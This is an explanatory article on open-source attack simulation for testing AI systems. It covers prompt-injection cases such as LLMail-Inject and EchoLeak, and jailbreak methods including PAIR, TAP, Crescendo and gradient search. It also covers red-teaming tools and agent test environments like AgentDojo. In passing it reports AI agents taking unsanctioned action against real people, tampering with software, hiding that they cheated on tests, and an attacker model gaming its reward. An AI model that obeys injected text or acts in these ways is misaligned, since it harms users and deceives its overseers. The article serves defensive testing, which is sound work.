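# Open-source attack simulation for testing AI safety, and its role in international cooperation

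## What attack simulation means for AI systems

Attack simulation tests an AI system by imitating an attacker under controlled conditions. AI companies do this before they release a model, and researchers do it to compare defences. Several governments now have AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI, and these also simulate attacks. Much of the software and many of the attacks are free to download. The practice grew out of computer security, where organisations have long paid specialists to try to break in, but systems that run on language models have a weakness of their own, which an email assistant illustrates well.

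Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the two latest emails. One of them, written by a stranger, includes a request to send a confirmation to an outside address. If the assistant sends the confirmation, which the worker never asked for, the stranger has steered it without needing a password or a click from the worker.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built this scenario and invited the public to attack it. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defences failed to flag it, and the assistant then called its email-sending tool with exactly the right recipient and text. At the hardest level, the attacker also had to extract a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. All the emails were synthetic, so successful attacks harmed nobody.

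*EchoLeak* (2025) is a case study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking text email. When the employee later asks Copilot for help, Copilot can process the email and leak internal company data. The attack worked even though Copilot already had a classifier for such attempts, a filter on outgoing links and browser rules against loading outside content.

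NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. As a result, a model can't reliably distinguish the worker's request from a sentence in a stranger's email. Attackers exploited a similar flaw in database software in much the same way decades ago.

In the example, the assistant is the *target*, the model, application or agent under attack. It is also an *agent*, because it carries out tasks with tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The stranger's buried request is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material an AI system reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. NIST calls this form indirect, and calls it direct when the user types the overriding instruction. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should make it refuse. *Red teaming*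 is the wider practice of probing a system for failures as an adversary would, by hand or automatically. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open community of software-security specialists, treats attack simulation as one part of red teaming.

### Three questions that get confused

"Is this model secure?" can mean at least three things, and a good answer to one of them says little about the others.

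Attack simulation can mean testing whether an AI system's safeguards hold against a hostile user. The user types prompts meant to jailbreak the system, and the victims, if any, are usually third parties whom the output would help to harm.

Attack simulation can mean testing whether a system resists hostile content. In this case the user is innocent and, as NIST points out, is often the one who gets hurt. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still forward a mailbox to a stranger, because sending an email doesn't look dangerous. Many of the contest entries looked like normal business mail, and the text classifiers that Abdelnabi and colleagues tested caught only 60 to 68 percent of the attacks.

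Or it can mean that the model could not itself carry out attacks. To find out, testers have the model act as the attacker, typically on a simulated network, and see how far it gets. In spring 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step cyber-attack simulations from start to finish. Testers want to measure the most a model can do, so they often remove its safeguards, as Anthropic did when it measured the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.8.

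Two Anthropic models illustrate the difference between capability and safeguards. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Fable keeps the abilities of the restricted Mythos model, but extra safety layers block cybersecurity tasks or pass them to a weaker model. The two models should therefore perform similarly on a capability test with the layers off, but differently on a safeguard test. Developers have started to report test results separately. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic evaluated malicious use by users and robustness to prompt injection as distinct items.

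Safeguards matter much less for an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, so its capabilities matter most. In mid-2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A capability score can show whether an AI system could carry out an attack, but not whether it would attack without being asked. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents under test at AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to tamper without authorisation with software that others depend on. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic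 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents of this kind.

### The threat model

Before testing, a team has to define its *threat model*, a description of the attacker it will imitate. The main parts are the attacker's goal, access, skill and budget. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could talk a clerk into opening the door, it gives them personnel files. If the bank chooses the wrong resources, the team will test the vault against an attacker the bank isn't worried about.

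The same holds for the email assistant, where each part of the threat model changes what the tester does.

NIST sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, corrupting what it does, stealing information and enabling misuse. To test for theft, the tester plants a secret in the mailbox and checks whether the assistant leaks it. To test for disruption, the tester plants an instruction telling the assistant to do a slow, pointless task, and measures the delay. An assistant might pass one test and fail the other.

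Access matters at least as much. A stranger can only send mail, an employee can also type to the assistant directly, and someone with the model's parameters can test attacks privately for as long as they like. The attacker's knowledge matters too. In the email contest, the organisers told participants which defences they faced and gave feedback on every attempt, but withheld the assistant's standing instructions, the exact names of its tools, and its replies. They argued that real attackers would know about as much, since descriptions of the defences are public.

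The contest gives an idea of how much an attacker's skill can change a result. Meta SecAlign is a model that its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection. On older test sets, most of which rely on a few hundred template phrases, fewer than 5 percent of attacks against it succeeded. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written and refined during the contest, 32 percent succeeded. The scenario also changed, so skill may not explain the whole gap, but the older tests alone would have greatly overstated the model's resistance.

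An attacker's budget covers time, money, computing power and the number of tries. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, while attacks had a 2.0 percent success rate on a broader test that allowed 15 attempts. The two tests also used different scenarios, so the extra attempts may not explain the difference. If the 129 scenarios are treated as independent draws, zero successes is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent, so the two figures may not conflict.

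Compute limits matter just as much when the model is the attacker. AISI found that raising the usual limits on an agent's compute changed both its measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

### Quick scans and persistent adversaries

Scans are among the cheapest tests. A program sends a long, fixed list of known attacks to the target and counts how many work. A team can easily repeat a scan every time a model changes, but scans miss a lot because the list does not adapt to the target's responses. OWASP also warns that resistance to a single message does not predict what happens over a long conversation, where a system that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth.

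Adversary simulation is at the other end of the range. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon et al., 2024) uses the term for exercises in which skilled people pursue one malicious goal, sometimes for weeks or months, with roughly the resources of the attacker they imitate. The paper cites IBM's rule of thumb that a conventional penetration test lasts from a day to a few weeks and a red-team exercise from several weeks to more than a month.

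Total hours are a poor guide to which of the two a test resembles. Ee and colleagues describe a 2023 event at the DEF CON hacker convention where about 2,200 people each had 50 minutes with the models, which comes to at most about 1,800 hours. They also describe OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, where 50 experts each spent 10 to 40 hours, or 500 to 2,000 hours in total. The totals overlap, but nobody at DEF CON had time to try an approach that takes an afternoon to develop.

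In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government announced in December 2025 that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of roughly 40-fold. But every system tested still had some way round its protections, and a tester with only an hour might well have reported the newer model as unbroken.

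The most elaborate exercise that Ee and colleagues describe was a RAND study of biological attacks. Fourteen teams of three played malicious planners, some with the internet and a language model and others with the internet alone, and eight specialists judged their plans. The teams without a model were a control group, which let RAND separate what the model added from what the planners could have found anyway. Exercises like this are expensive, so Ee and colleagues would keep them for threats that could plausibly be catastrophic. That seems right, since a scan is enough to catch a careless mistake in a customer-service chatbot.

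No amount of testing can fully settle whether a model is safe from attack. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Testing is still useful because blocking the easy attacks can make a successful attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. It therefore seems best to read a test result as a rough estimate of that effort.

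### Where the practice comes from

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) traces red teaming back to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, military wargames and the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. Hackers later became part of this history through computer security. Officials treated them mostly as criminals in the 1980s, but the US Senate invited a group of them to testify in 1998, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders for the flaws they found.

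Penetration testing, in which hired specialists look for weaknesses in a system and use them to break in, became a profession with shared tools. Two of these tools are open to anyone, including criminals: the network scanner Nmap, which Gordon Lyon released in 1997, and Metasploit, a library of ready-made attacks that H. D. Moore started in 2003.

Much of this carries over to AI, but reporting a single pass or fail for each attack does not. An attack on an unpatched server tends to work every time or not at all, whereas an attack on a language model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. OWASP therefore tells testers to repeat each attack and report how often it works. The inherited term "red teaming" is also disputed. Singh and colleagues quote a practitioner who says security people get annoyed when others use it for work on fairness or transparency.

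The security field also supplied a common language for describing attacks. ATT&CK, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, sorts intruders' behaviour into tactics (what the intruder is trying to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how they try to achieve it). Two teams that use it can compare which techniques they have and haven't tried. ATT&CK covers computers, networks and accounts, but CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* notes that it doesn't cover corrupting a model's training data or copying a model by sending it queries.

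ATLAS fills that gap. MITRE and Microsoft released it with eleven other organisations in October 2020, and MITRE describes it as a "living knowledge base" that draws on real attacks and red-team demonstrations. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, such as gaining initial access or getting stolen data out, so most of an attacker's goals against an AI system are the same as against other computer systems. The other two tactics are getting access to a model and preparing an attack tailored to it.

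### What "open source" covers

In ordinary software, "open source" means that the code is public. An attack simulation has four parts that can be published: the code that runs the test, the attacks, the rule for what counts as a success, and the results. Developers do not always publish all four. AISI made its testing framework, Inspect, public in April 2024, but CSET notes that teams who use it must supply their own test data. Abdelnabi and colleagues released nearly everything: the contest platform, details of the defences, and all the attacks with their annotations. They report that the organisers of one comparable contest published no attack data, and that the organisers of another published only a lower-quality part of theirs.

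The rule for what counts as a successful attack can change the reported success rate tenfold. Of the 208,095 distinct attacks in the email contest, about 29,000 (14 percent) made the assistant call its tool correctly, and about 3,000 (1.4 percent) did so without a defence detecting them. Either percentage could accurately be reported as the success rate.

Comparing test results is a large part of why states might want to share attack tools. According to NIST, results in the field are routinely incomparable because researchers start from different assumptions and methods. If two governments test the same model and get different numbers, a shared harness (the software that delivers the attacks and records the replies), attack set and scoring rule let them find out why. A government can also rerun another's test on its own machines, which requires less trust than accepting a report, and a small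 institute can start from working code. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test advanced models jointly, and an international network of AI testing institutes now meets to compare methods.

Sharing attack simulations has drawbacks. Developers can tune a defence to pass a published attack set without making it much safer. Attackers read the same material, and MITRE lists searching published research on AI vulnerabilities as an attack technique. AISI has released only parts of the software behind its evaluations.

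## How an open-source attack tool works

Most published attack tools have the same few parts and run the same loop, though projects use different names for the parts. To see what the parts do, suppose a library puts an assistant on its website and instructs it never to reveal the codeword "marigold". The codeword is a harmless stand-in for a password or a customer's record, and the tester wants to find out whether a visitor to the website could extract it.

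### The parts of a tool

The *connector* sends messages to the target and returns the replies. The target can be a model on its own or a finished application, and the choice affects the result because the library's assistant may have filters that the underlying model lacks. Microsoft's *PyRIT*, a toolkit for attacking AI systems, can also operate a web browser, so a tester can attack a product that has no programming interface.

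The *seed objective* is what the attack should achieve, here "make the assistant reveal its codeword". An *attack module* turns the objective into a message. Some tools need more than the objective. In Promptfoo, a tool for application developers, testers also describe the application's purpose to guide the writing of the attacks, according to the manual page *Red team Configuration*. An attack on the library's assistant might then mention overdue books.

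A *transformation* rewrites the message before the connector sends it, for instance by translating it or changing its encoding. The security company Dreadnode supplies more than 450 transformations with its toolkit. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) explains that having so many is useful because developers train most models to refuse harmful requests mainly in ordinary English. A model may therefore refuse a request in English but accept it in a less common language. Changing the encoding is fast and gives the same result every time. Translating the message or rewriting it in another persona requires a language model, which makes the process slower and harder to repeat, but the result is closer to what a real attacker would write.

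The *conversation manager* keeps the history of the exchange, so that a later message can build on an earlier reply.

The *scorer* checks each reply against the objective. To check for the codeword, a program can search the reply for "marigold". A text search cannot determine whether a reply contains dangerous advice, so for questions like that most tools use a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether the attack succeeded. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a common arrangement of three language models, in which one writes the attacks, one is the target and one grades the replies.

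Finally, the tool writes a *log* and a *report*. The scanner garak logs each reply when it arrives and again when it is scored, and lists the successful attacks in a separate file, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Because the replies are saved, a tester who later distrusts the scorer can rescore them without repeating the attacks.

### The loop

Put together, the parts run roughly like this:

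```
for each objective:
    start a new conversation with the target
    repeat until the budget runs out:
        message = attack module proposes(objective, history)
        message = transform(message)
        reply   = send(message) through the connector
        score   = scorer(objective, reply)
        add message, reply and score to the history and the log
        if score >= threshold: stop
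write report from log
```

In the library test, the attack module might begin with a direct request for the codeword. The assistant refuses, and the scorer returns 0. The module then recasts the request as a word game, and the assistant gives away the first letter. A scorer that searches for "marigold" would still return 0, but a judge model might return 0.3 for the partial leak, which gives the module a reason to keep trying word games. On the third attempt, the assistant gives the whole word, the score reaches the threshold and the loop stops.

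A small change can make the test result wrong. If a transformation had put the request into French, the assistant might have answered "souci", the French for marigold, and the search would have recorded a failed attack even though the codeword had leaked. The search can just as easily record a false success, because an assistant that merely repeats an attack message containing the codeword will seem to have leaked it. Garak includes two dummy targets for checking for such errors, one that returns nothing and one that echoes whatever it receives.

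A model's replies vary from run to run, so garak also collects five replies per prompt by default and reports the failure rate across all of them.

### Families of attack

Automated attacks differ mostly in the "propose" step. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) probably offers the best comparison, because it puts 37 published attacks into one framework. It tests the 35 that work without access to a model's internals against ten models that accept images as well as text, and 26 of those against ten further models. All the targets were current in late 2025. The goals came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if the judge model gave the reply the top score of 5, for full compliance.

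The simplest attack module sends the objective inside a stored template, a wording that has worked before. This is cheap and requires only the ability to send text. Against GPT-5.2, the cheapest methods used fewer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually charge), while the most expensive used 9.4 million. Templates fail once a developer has trained the model to recognise them. A method that combines known templates succeeded on 7 percent of the objectives against GPT-5.2 and on none against Claude Haiku 4.5, but on 98.5 percent against Mistral Large 3 and 99 percent against DeepSeek-R1. A template scan is therefore useful for finding models that nobody has hardened, but not for ranking the rest.

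One exception is Mousetrap, which hides the request under layers of logic. It succeeded on 97.5 percent of the goals against GPT-5.2 and on none against Claude Haiku 4.5.

An attacker model can succeed more often by revising its attempts. In a method called PAIR, it rewrites the message in response to the target's refusal. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, tries several rewrites at once, drops the least promising and continues from the rest. Both methods need only the target's replies, so they work on closed models, but every attempt requires a call to the target and usually further calls to the attacker and the judge.

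More searching does not reliably produce more success. Against GPT-5.2, PAIR succeeded on 38.5 percent of the goals and the more elaborate TAP on 11 percent. GPTFuzzer, which mutates stored templates, also reached 11 percent, using 9.4 million tokens in 9,705 calls. Search also follows the score even when the scorer is wrong. If the judge in the library test treated any mention of flowers as a leak, the attacker model would soon settle on asking about flowers.

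*Gradient-based search* needs the model's weights (its trained parameters), so a tester can run it directly only on an open-weight model or with the developer's help. The tester chooses *y*, the opening of a compliant answer, and uses a program to look for an input *x* that makes the model likely to produce it. The search minimises −log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ), where θ is the weights. The gradient shows which small changes to *x* would lower this number, and the program makes a change, recalculates and repeats. The program can adjust every pixel of an image slightly, but text is harder because it has to swap whole tokens.

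The attack mostly requires computing time on the tester's own machines. The resulting text can look like gibberish, which a filter can catch, so Wang and colleagues' formulation limits how unnatural the text may become. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Zou and others showed that strings developed on one model family can also work on another. A tester can therefore develop an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, though it may not work there.

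A *multi-turn attack* spreads the request over a conversation. The best-known method, Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and escalates step by step. It needs a target that retains the conversation, and it uses many tokens. Against GPT-5.2, it used 6.1 million tokens in 1,161 calls, or over 5,000 per call, compared with about 1,000 for GPTFuzzer, presumably because each call includes the conversation so far. Crescendo succeeded on 32.5 percent of the goals against GPT-5.2 and 9 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra turns alone achieve little, as RedQueen, another multi-turn method, failed on every goal against both models.

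The strongest methods in the comparison combine several of these ideas and use a team of models. X-Teaming, in which the models cooperate over a conversation, succeeded on 75.5 percent of the goals against GPT-5.2. EvoSynth, which evolves the program that produces the attacks, succeeded on 99 percent against GPT-5.2, 74 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100 percent against the other 18 models. Seven of OpenRT's ten authors also worked on EvoSynth, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the test.

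Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 49 percent across models and attacks, and about 23 percent for GPT-5.2. These averages understate the danger from a capable attacker, who would use the most effective method, which worked 99 percent of the time against GPT-5.2.

### Training a model to attack

A tester can use reinforcement learning to train a model that is good at writing attacks in general, instead of starting a new search for each goal. The model makes many attempts, and an automatic reward strengthens whatever worked. Earlier projects mostly rewarded attacks that set off a content-safety filter, so their models learned to provoke insults and obscenities but learned little about, say, malicious code.

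In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to train an attacker that could handle goals it had never seen. They took 21 goals from garak, trained on 15 and held back six. Most of the training goals involved offensive language. The held-back goals all concerned code and terminal output, such as getting the target to write malware or recommend software packages that don't exist.

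For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric of five yes-or-no questions. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then received a goal, an example and a disguise, and wrote an attack. A judge model applied the rubric to the target's answer. In the best configuration, the reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output too garbled to contain an attack.

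Training raised the small model's success rate on the training goals from 33.9 to 85 percent in the best version, but on the held-back goals only from 20.9 to 29.4 percent. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8 percent on the held-back goals, although it had not scored highest in validation on the familiar ones. The training therefore generalised only partly, and success on familiar goals was a poor guide to which version would generalise best.

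The two sets of figures also come from different scorers. A judge model scored the familiar goals, while garak's detectors, which mostly search for patterns in text, scored the new ones. Those detectors missed malicious code in languages they didn't cover, such as PowerShell, which lowered the measured success rate. On some new goals, both the trained and the untrained model scored zero because the automatically written instructions no longer matched what the detector checked for.

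Such training can go wrong. In an earlier pilot, Padmakumar and colleagues trained models on single goals, using garak's detectors to supply the reward. The malware detector checked only whether the reply contained code, since no program can reliably tell malware from legitimate software. The model learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which earned the reward without revealing any weakness in the target. The researchers saw no significant cases of this when they trained models on many goals with detailed rubrics. The trained models' successful attacks were still slightly less varied than the untrained model's, and an extra reward for variety helped in one configuration but made training collapse in another.

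A university laboratory could afford the training. It used 16 H100 graphics processors for about 15 hours per pass through the data, and the best version took three passes, or roughly 720 processor-hours. Because computing power was limited, each result comes from a single run, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary. Each pass involved around 180,000 attacks on the target (36,220 prompts with five attempts each). A commercial provider might well block an account that did this, so open-weight models are the natural targets for training. Using the finished attacker only requires sending messages to the target.

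### How the tools differ

All these families fit into the same loop, so the main difference between tools is how they organise the tester's work.

| Tool | What the tester sets up | Natural use |
|---|---|---|
| garak | A scan with ready-made probes | Checking a model or application for known weaknesses |
| PyRIT | Scripted attacks, often over several turns | Investigation by a specialist |
| Promptfoo | A configuration file kept with an application's code | Checking each new version of a product |
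| Project Moonshot | Benchmarks together with attack modules | Comparing models, then probing them |
| OpenRT | A grid of attacks and models | Research on text and image attacks |
| AI-Infra-Guard | A scan of servers, agent tools and models | Securing the software around a model |
| Inspect | A dataset, a procedure and a scorer | Building new evaluations of any kind |

Garak is the tool closest to a conventional security scanner, and NVIDIA compares it to Nmap and Metasploit. A tester names a target, and garak runs every active probe by default. Version 0.18.0, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, has more than 190 probes, each paired with suitable detectors. A beginner can get a usable report from one command because others have already chosen the probes, which is most of the work, and matched them with detectors. Garak also has some adaptive probes, including a version of TAP, so the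 distinction between a scanner and an attack framework is now less clear.

PyRIT leaves more to the tester, who can combine its components in Python to build, for example, a multi-turn attack with two transformations and a custom scorer. That suits specialists with an unusual target, but Dheekonda and colleagues object that testers must know which attack fits which target to use it well. Microsoft now also offers a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, which should help. PyRIT is at version 1.2.1, and Rubinlake's *PyRIT Valuta* gives its licence as MIT, which, like Apache 2.0, allows anyone to use and modify the code.

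Promptfoo, also under the MIT licence and now part of OpenAI, is built for application developers. Its tests can run in a project's build process, the automatic checks that follow each change to the code. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* includes an example that runs a full scan at 2 a.m. every day. For the library, this would catch a common accident, in which someone rewrites the assistant's instructions to make it friendlier and deletes the line about the codeword. A nightly scan has to be fairly quick and cheap, though, so it is unlikely to include a prolonged attack.

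Project Moonshot, a tool from Singapore, combines benchmarks and attacks. A benchmark sends every model the same questions, so the results are easy to compare. Testers use the attack modules to look for failures the benchmark missed. They can also type a message once and see how several models respond.

OpenRT is mainly a research tool. It runs many attacks in parallel and lets researchers swap the target, the attack or the judge without changing anything else. Its main contribution is its range, particularly of attacks that use images. Ten of its 37 methods do so, for instance by placing the text of a request inside a picture. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, PyRIT has nine published methods and most of the other frameworks cover only text. The comparison counts methods from published papers, which favours tools that collect published attacks over toolkits for building new ones.

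Unlike most of the other tools, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard looks for known vulnerabilities in the programs that run models and in the tool servers that agents connect to. These checks matter because the library's assistant could resist every message in every test set and still run on a server with an unpatched vulnerability. AI-Infra-Guard can also test models for jailbreaks.

Inspect is the most general of the seven. The introductory example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* uses short stories about people moving objects to test whether a model can work out what each person believes, and it involves no attacker. An evaluation consists of a dataset, one or more "solvers" that carry out the procedure, and a scorer. For the library test, the dataset would hold the objective, a solver would conduct the conversation and the scorer would search for the codeword. Inspect can also run agents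 in a sandbox, an isolated environment where their actions can't affect real systems. According to the institute's page on the Python Package Index, Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) is listed with a date of 26 September and an MIT licence.

All of these projects change quickly. Padmakumar and colleagues used garak 0.13.0, which is five minor versions behind the current one. Socket, a software-security company, lists 407 published versions of Promptfoo on its page *promptfoo*. Two testers who say they "ran garak" may have sent different attacks and scored them differently, so a useful report includes the version and settings.

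### An agent that runs the tools

Dreadnode's toolkit has more than 45 attacks and 130 scorers in addition to its 450 transformations. Testers need experience to choose among them and have to write code to connect them. Dheekonda and colleagues, who work at Dreadnode, had an AI agent do both. The tester types a goal in plain language, and the agent picks the attacks, writes a Python script that runs the loop, executes it and produces a report. The tester can then ask for a different approach. Anyone can inspect the script or run it again.

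In the paper's test, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, with 68 goals that covered harmful content and bias. The agent used TAP, Crescendo, and Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP), a method related to TAP. It combined them with four transformations and also ran them with none. Another model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual attempts, and the tester wrote no code. The paper reports a success rate of about 85 percent.

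That figure matches the 573 "findings" among the 674 attacks, where a finding is any attack that scored at least 0.3 out of 1. But the same results list only 401 attacks as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore be refusals, which is exactly the number of findings in the lowest severity band. The success rate for full jailbreaks alone was 59.5 percent.

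Llama Scout was also a fairly easy target. When an attacker model made repeated attempts with plain, untransformed requests, it had an 80 percent success rate by the paper's measure. Attacks that changed the encoding did slightly worse, at 75 percent.

The paper reports a 100 percent success rate for Crescendo. Wang and colleagues also used Crescendo against Llama Scout, and it succeeded on 30.5 percent of their goals. They used different goals and a different attacker model, and they counted only full compliance as success. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, so results for attacks with the same name may not be comparable across tools.

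The claim that the agent cuts the work "from weeks to hours" is only partly based on measurement. The work did take three hours with the agent, but no human team did the same job for comparison, so the "weeks" figure is the company's account of ordinary practice. Dheekonda and colleagues say that a full assessment, with more attacks and goals, would take days. They also acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, so it could be fast and still miss the approach an experienced tester would have tried first.

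### What skill a tester still needs

Automation reduces the need for programming. A tester can start a garak scan with one command or direct Dreadnode's agent in ordinary English, without knowing the research on jailbreaks. NVIDIA writes on garak's website that the aim is to "lift the LLM security poverty line", meaning to give basic testing to organisations that can't afford specialists. Automation also helps attackers with little skill.

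Some evidence suggests that automated attacks also succeed more often. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent. The people who automated their attacks may have been better at attacking, so the difference probably overstates what a beginner would gain from a tool.

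Someone still has to choose and state the goal. Padmakumar and colleagues got zeros on some goals because a model had reworded them, and an inexperienced tester could easily have mistaken those zeros for a sign that the target was safe. Someone also has to read the replies. A person who checks what counted as a finding in Dreadnode's test will interpret its 85 percent figure quite differently. Dreadnode's platform lets testers correct the judge's verdicts and then recalculates the totals, but this helps only if they can tell when the judge is wrong.

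Microsoft has taken a similar view of PyRIT, which began in 2022 as a set of scripts. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the company said the tool does the tedious work and shows where the risks might be, for a security professional to explore, but does not replace manual red teaming.

These tools are likely to save a small AI institute more on programmers than on specialists. Padmakumar and colleagues describe replies in which the target refused to write the malicious part of a program but supplied the rest. Whether such a reply is dangerous depends on how hard the missing part would be to write, and they found that judging this generally takes a security expert.

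## Simulated attacks on AI agents

A scorer can judge a chatbot by its replies, but an agent also acts, and its replies may not mention what it did. An email assistant that forwards the mailbox to a stranger and then writes a good summary would pass any test based only on the summary. The attack also takes several steps, since the agent has to open the right email, read the hostile text and then call the sending tool. A list of prompts can't reproduce these steps because it doesn't include a mailbox. Testers therefore build a small simulated environment for the agent to work in.

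### Building a test world

One example is a banking assistant modelled on one of the four settings in AgentDojo, an open environment for testing prompt injection (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024). The tester starts with a *user task*, such as paying an £80 electricity bill stored in a file. The tester then creates the *state*, which is the data the agent can read or change. Here it consists of an invented balance, past payments and a few files. The agent also needs *tools*, short functions that read a file, list payments or send money. Sending money only adds a line to a list, so a mistake loses no real money.

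The tester then plants the attack by filling a placeholder in the bill with an instruction to send £50 to another account. The placeholder is at a point where an outsider could plausibly have written something. AgentDojo stores the sequence of tool calls that solves each user task, which helps the tester put the hostile text where the agent will read it. If the agent never opened the file, its failure to send the money would not show that it can resist the attack.

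While the agent works, the harness records every tool call. When the agent stops, two short checks compare the state before and after:

```
task done     = the new payments include £80 to the electricity company
attack worked = the new payments include £50 to the attacker's account
```

These checks don't need a judge model, which could make mistakes or fall for the injection itself.

The final state can still mislead. If the agent tries to send the £50 and the tool rejects the payment because the balance is too low, the state shows no theft, but the record shows that the agent obeyed the attacker. The record also shows how an agent reached a correct result, which matters because models take shortcuts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

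AgentDojo makes new tests easy to add because it pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which gave 629 tests. Adding one goal to the office setting, which has 40 user tasks, creates 40 more tests. By June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reported over 900 combinations.

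### Why refusing everything is a bad result

The agent in the banking test can pay the bill, pay the attacker, do both or do neither. Debenedetti and colleagues summarise such outcomes with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attacker's goal is met, whatever happened to the user's task. *Utility under attack* is the share in which the agent finishes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. Here are three imaginary agents, each with 100 tests:

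| Agent | Bill only | Both | Attacker only | Neither | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10% | 80% |
| Obedient | 30 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 60% | 30% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

If agents were ranked only by how rarely attacks succeed, one that refuses everything would come first, but nobody would use it. It would also help an attacker who only wants to disrupt the bank's service, since any suspicious sentence they planted would stop the agent from working. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore also count tests that fall short on utility as successes for an attacker with no particular goal.

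A low attack success rate can also be a sign of incompetence. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. To detect this, testers also run the user tasks without an attack. If an agent can't pay an ordinary bill, its failure to pay a fraudulent one doesn't show that it can resist attacks.

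Defences involve the same trade-off. One defence in the study stopped the agent whenever a classifier detected an injection, but the classifier raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Another had the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted text, which cut attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5 percent. An agent that only has to summarise emails, for instance, can give up the tool for sending them. This defence would not help in the banking example, because the agent needs the payment tool to pay the bill. In 17 percent of the tests, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

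### How the public environments differ

Three other public environments make different choices about what to simulate.

| Environment | Who is hostile | How the tools work | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | An outsider who plants text | Code that reads and changes a stored state | The final state |
| InjecAgent | An outsider who plants text | A prewritten reply that contains the attack | The agent's next step or two |
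| AgentHarm | The user | Code that gives fixed answers | The tool calls, against a rubric |
| ToolEmu | Nobody | A language model imitates them | Accidental harm, as judged by a language model |

InjecAgent (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is the simplest. It gives the agent a prewritten tool response containing the hostile content, as if the agent had already fetched it, and records what the agent does next. If the attack is meant to steal data, a language model simulates one more tool response so that the tester can see whether the agent sends the data on. Combining 17 user requests with 62 attacks gave 1,054 tests. They are quick to run, but they can't show whether an agent would have found the hostile text on its own or recovered later.

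AgentHarm tests whether an agent will help a malicious user. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 harmful tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, and expanded them to 440 by leaving out details or adding hints. Each harmful task has a harmless version, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, to show how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse. The rubrics give partial credit for each correct step, so a jailbreak scores low if the agent complies but gets most steps wrong. They use a judge model only for narrow checks, such as whether an email asks for a passport.

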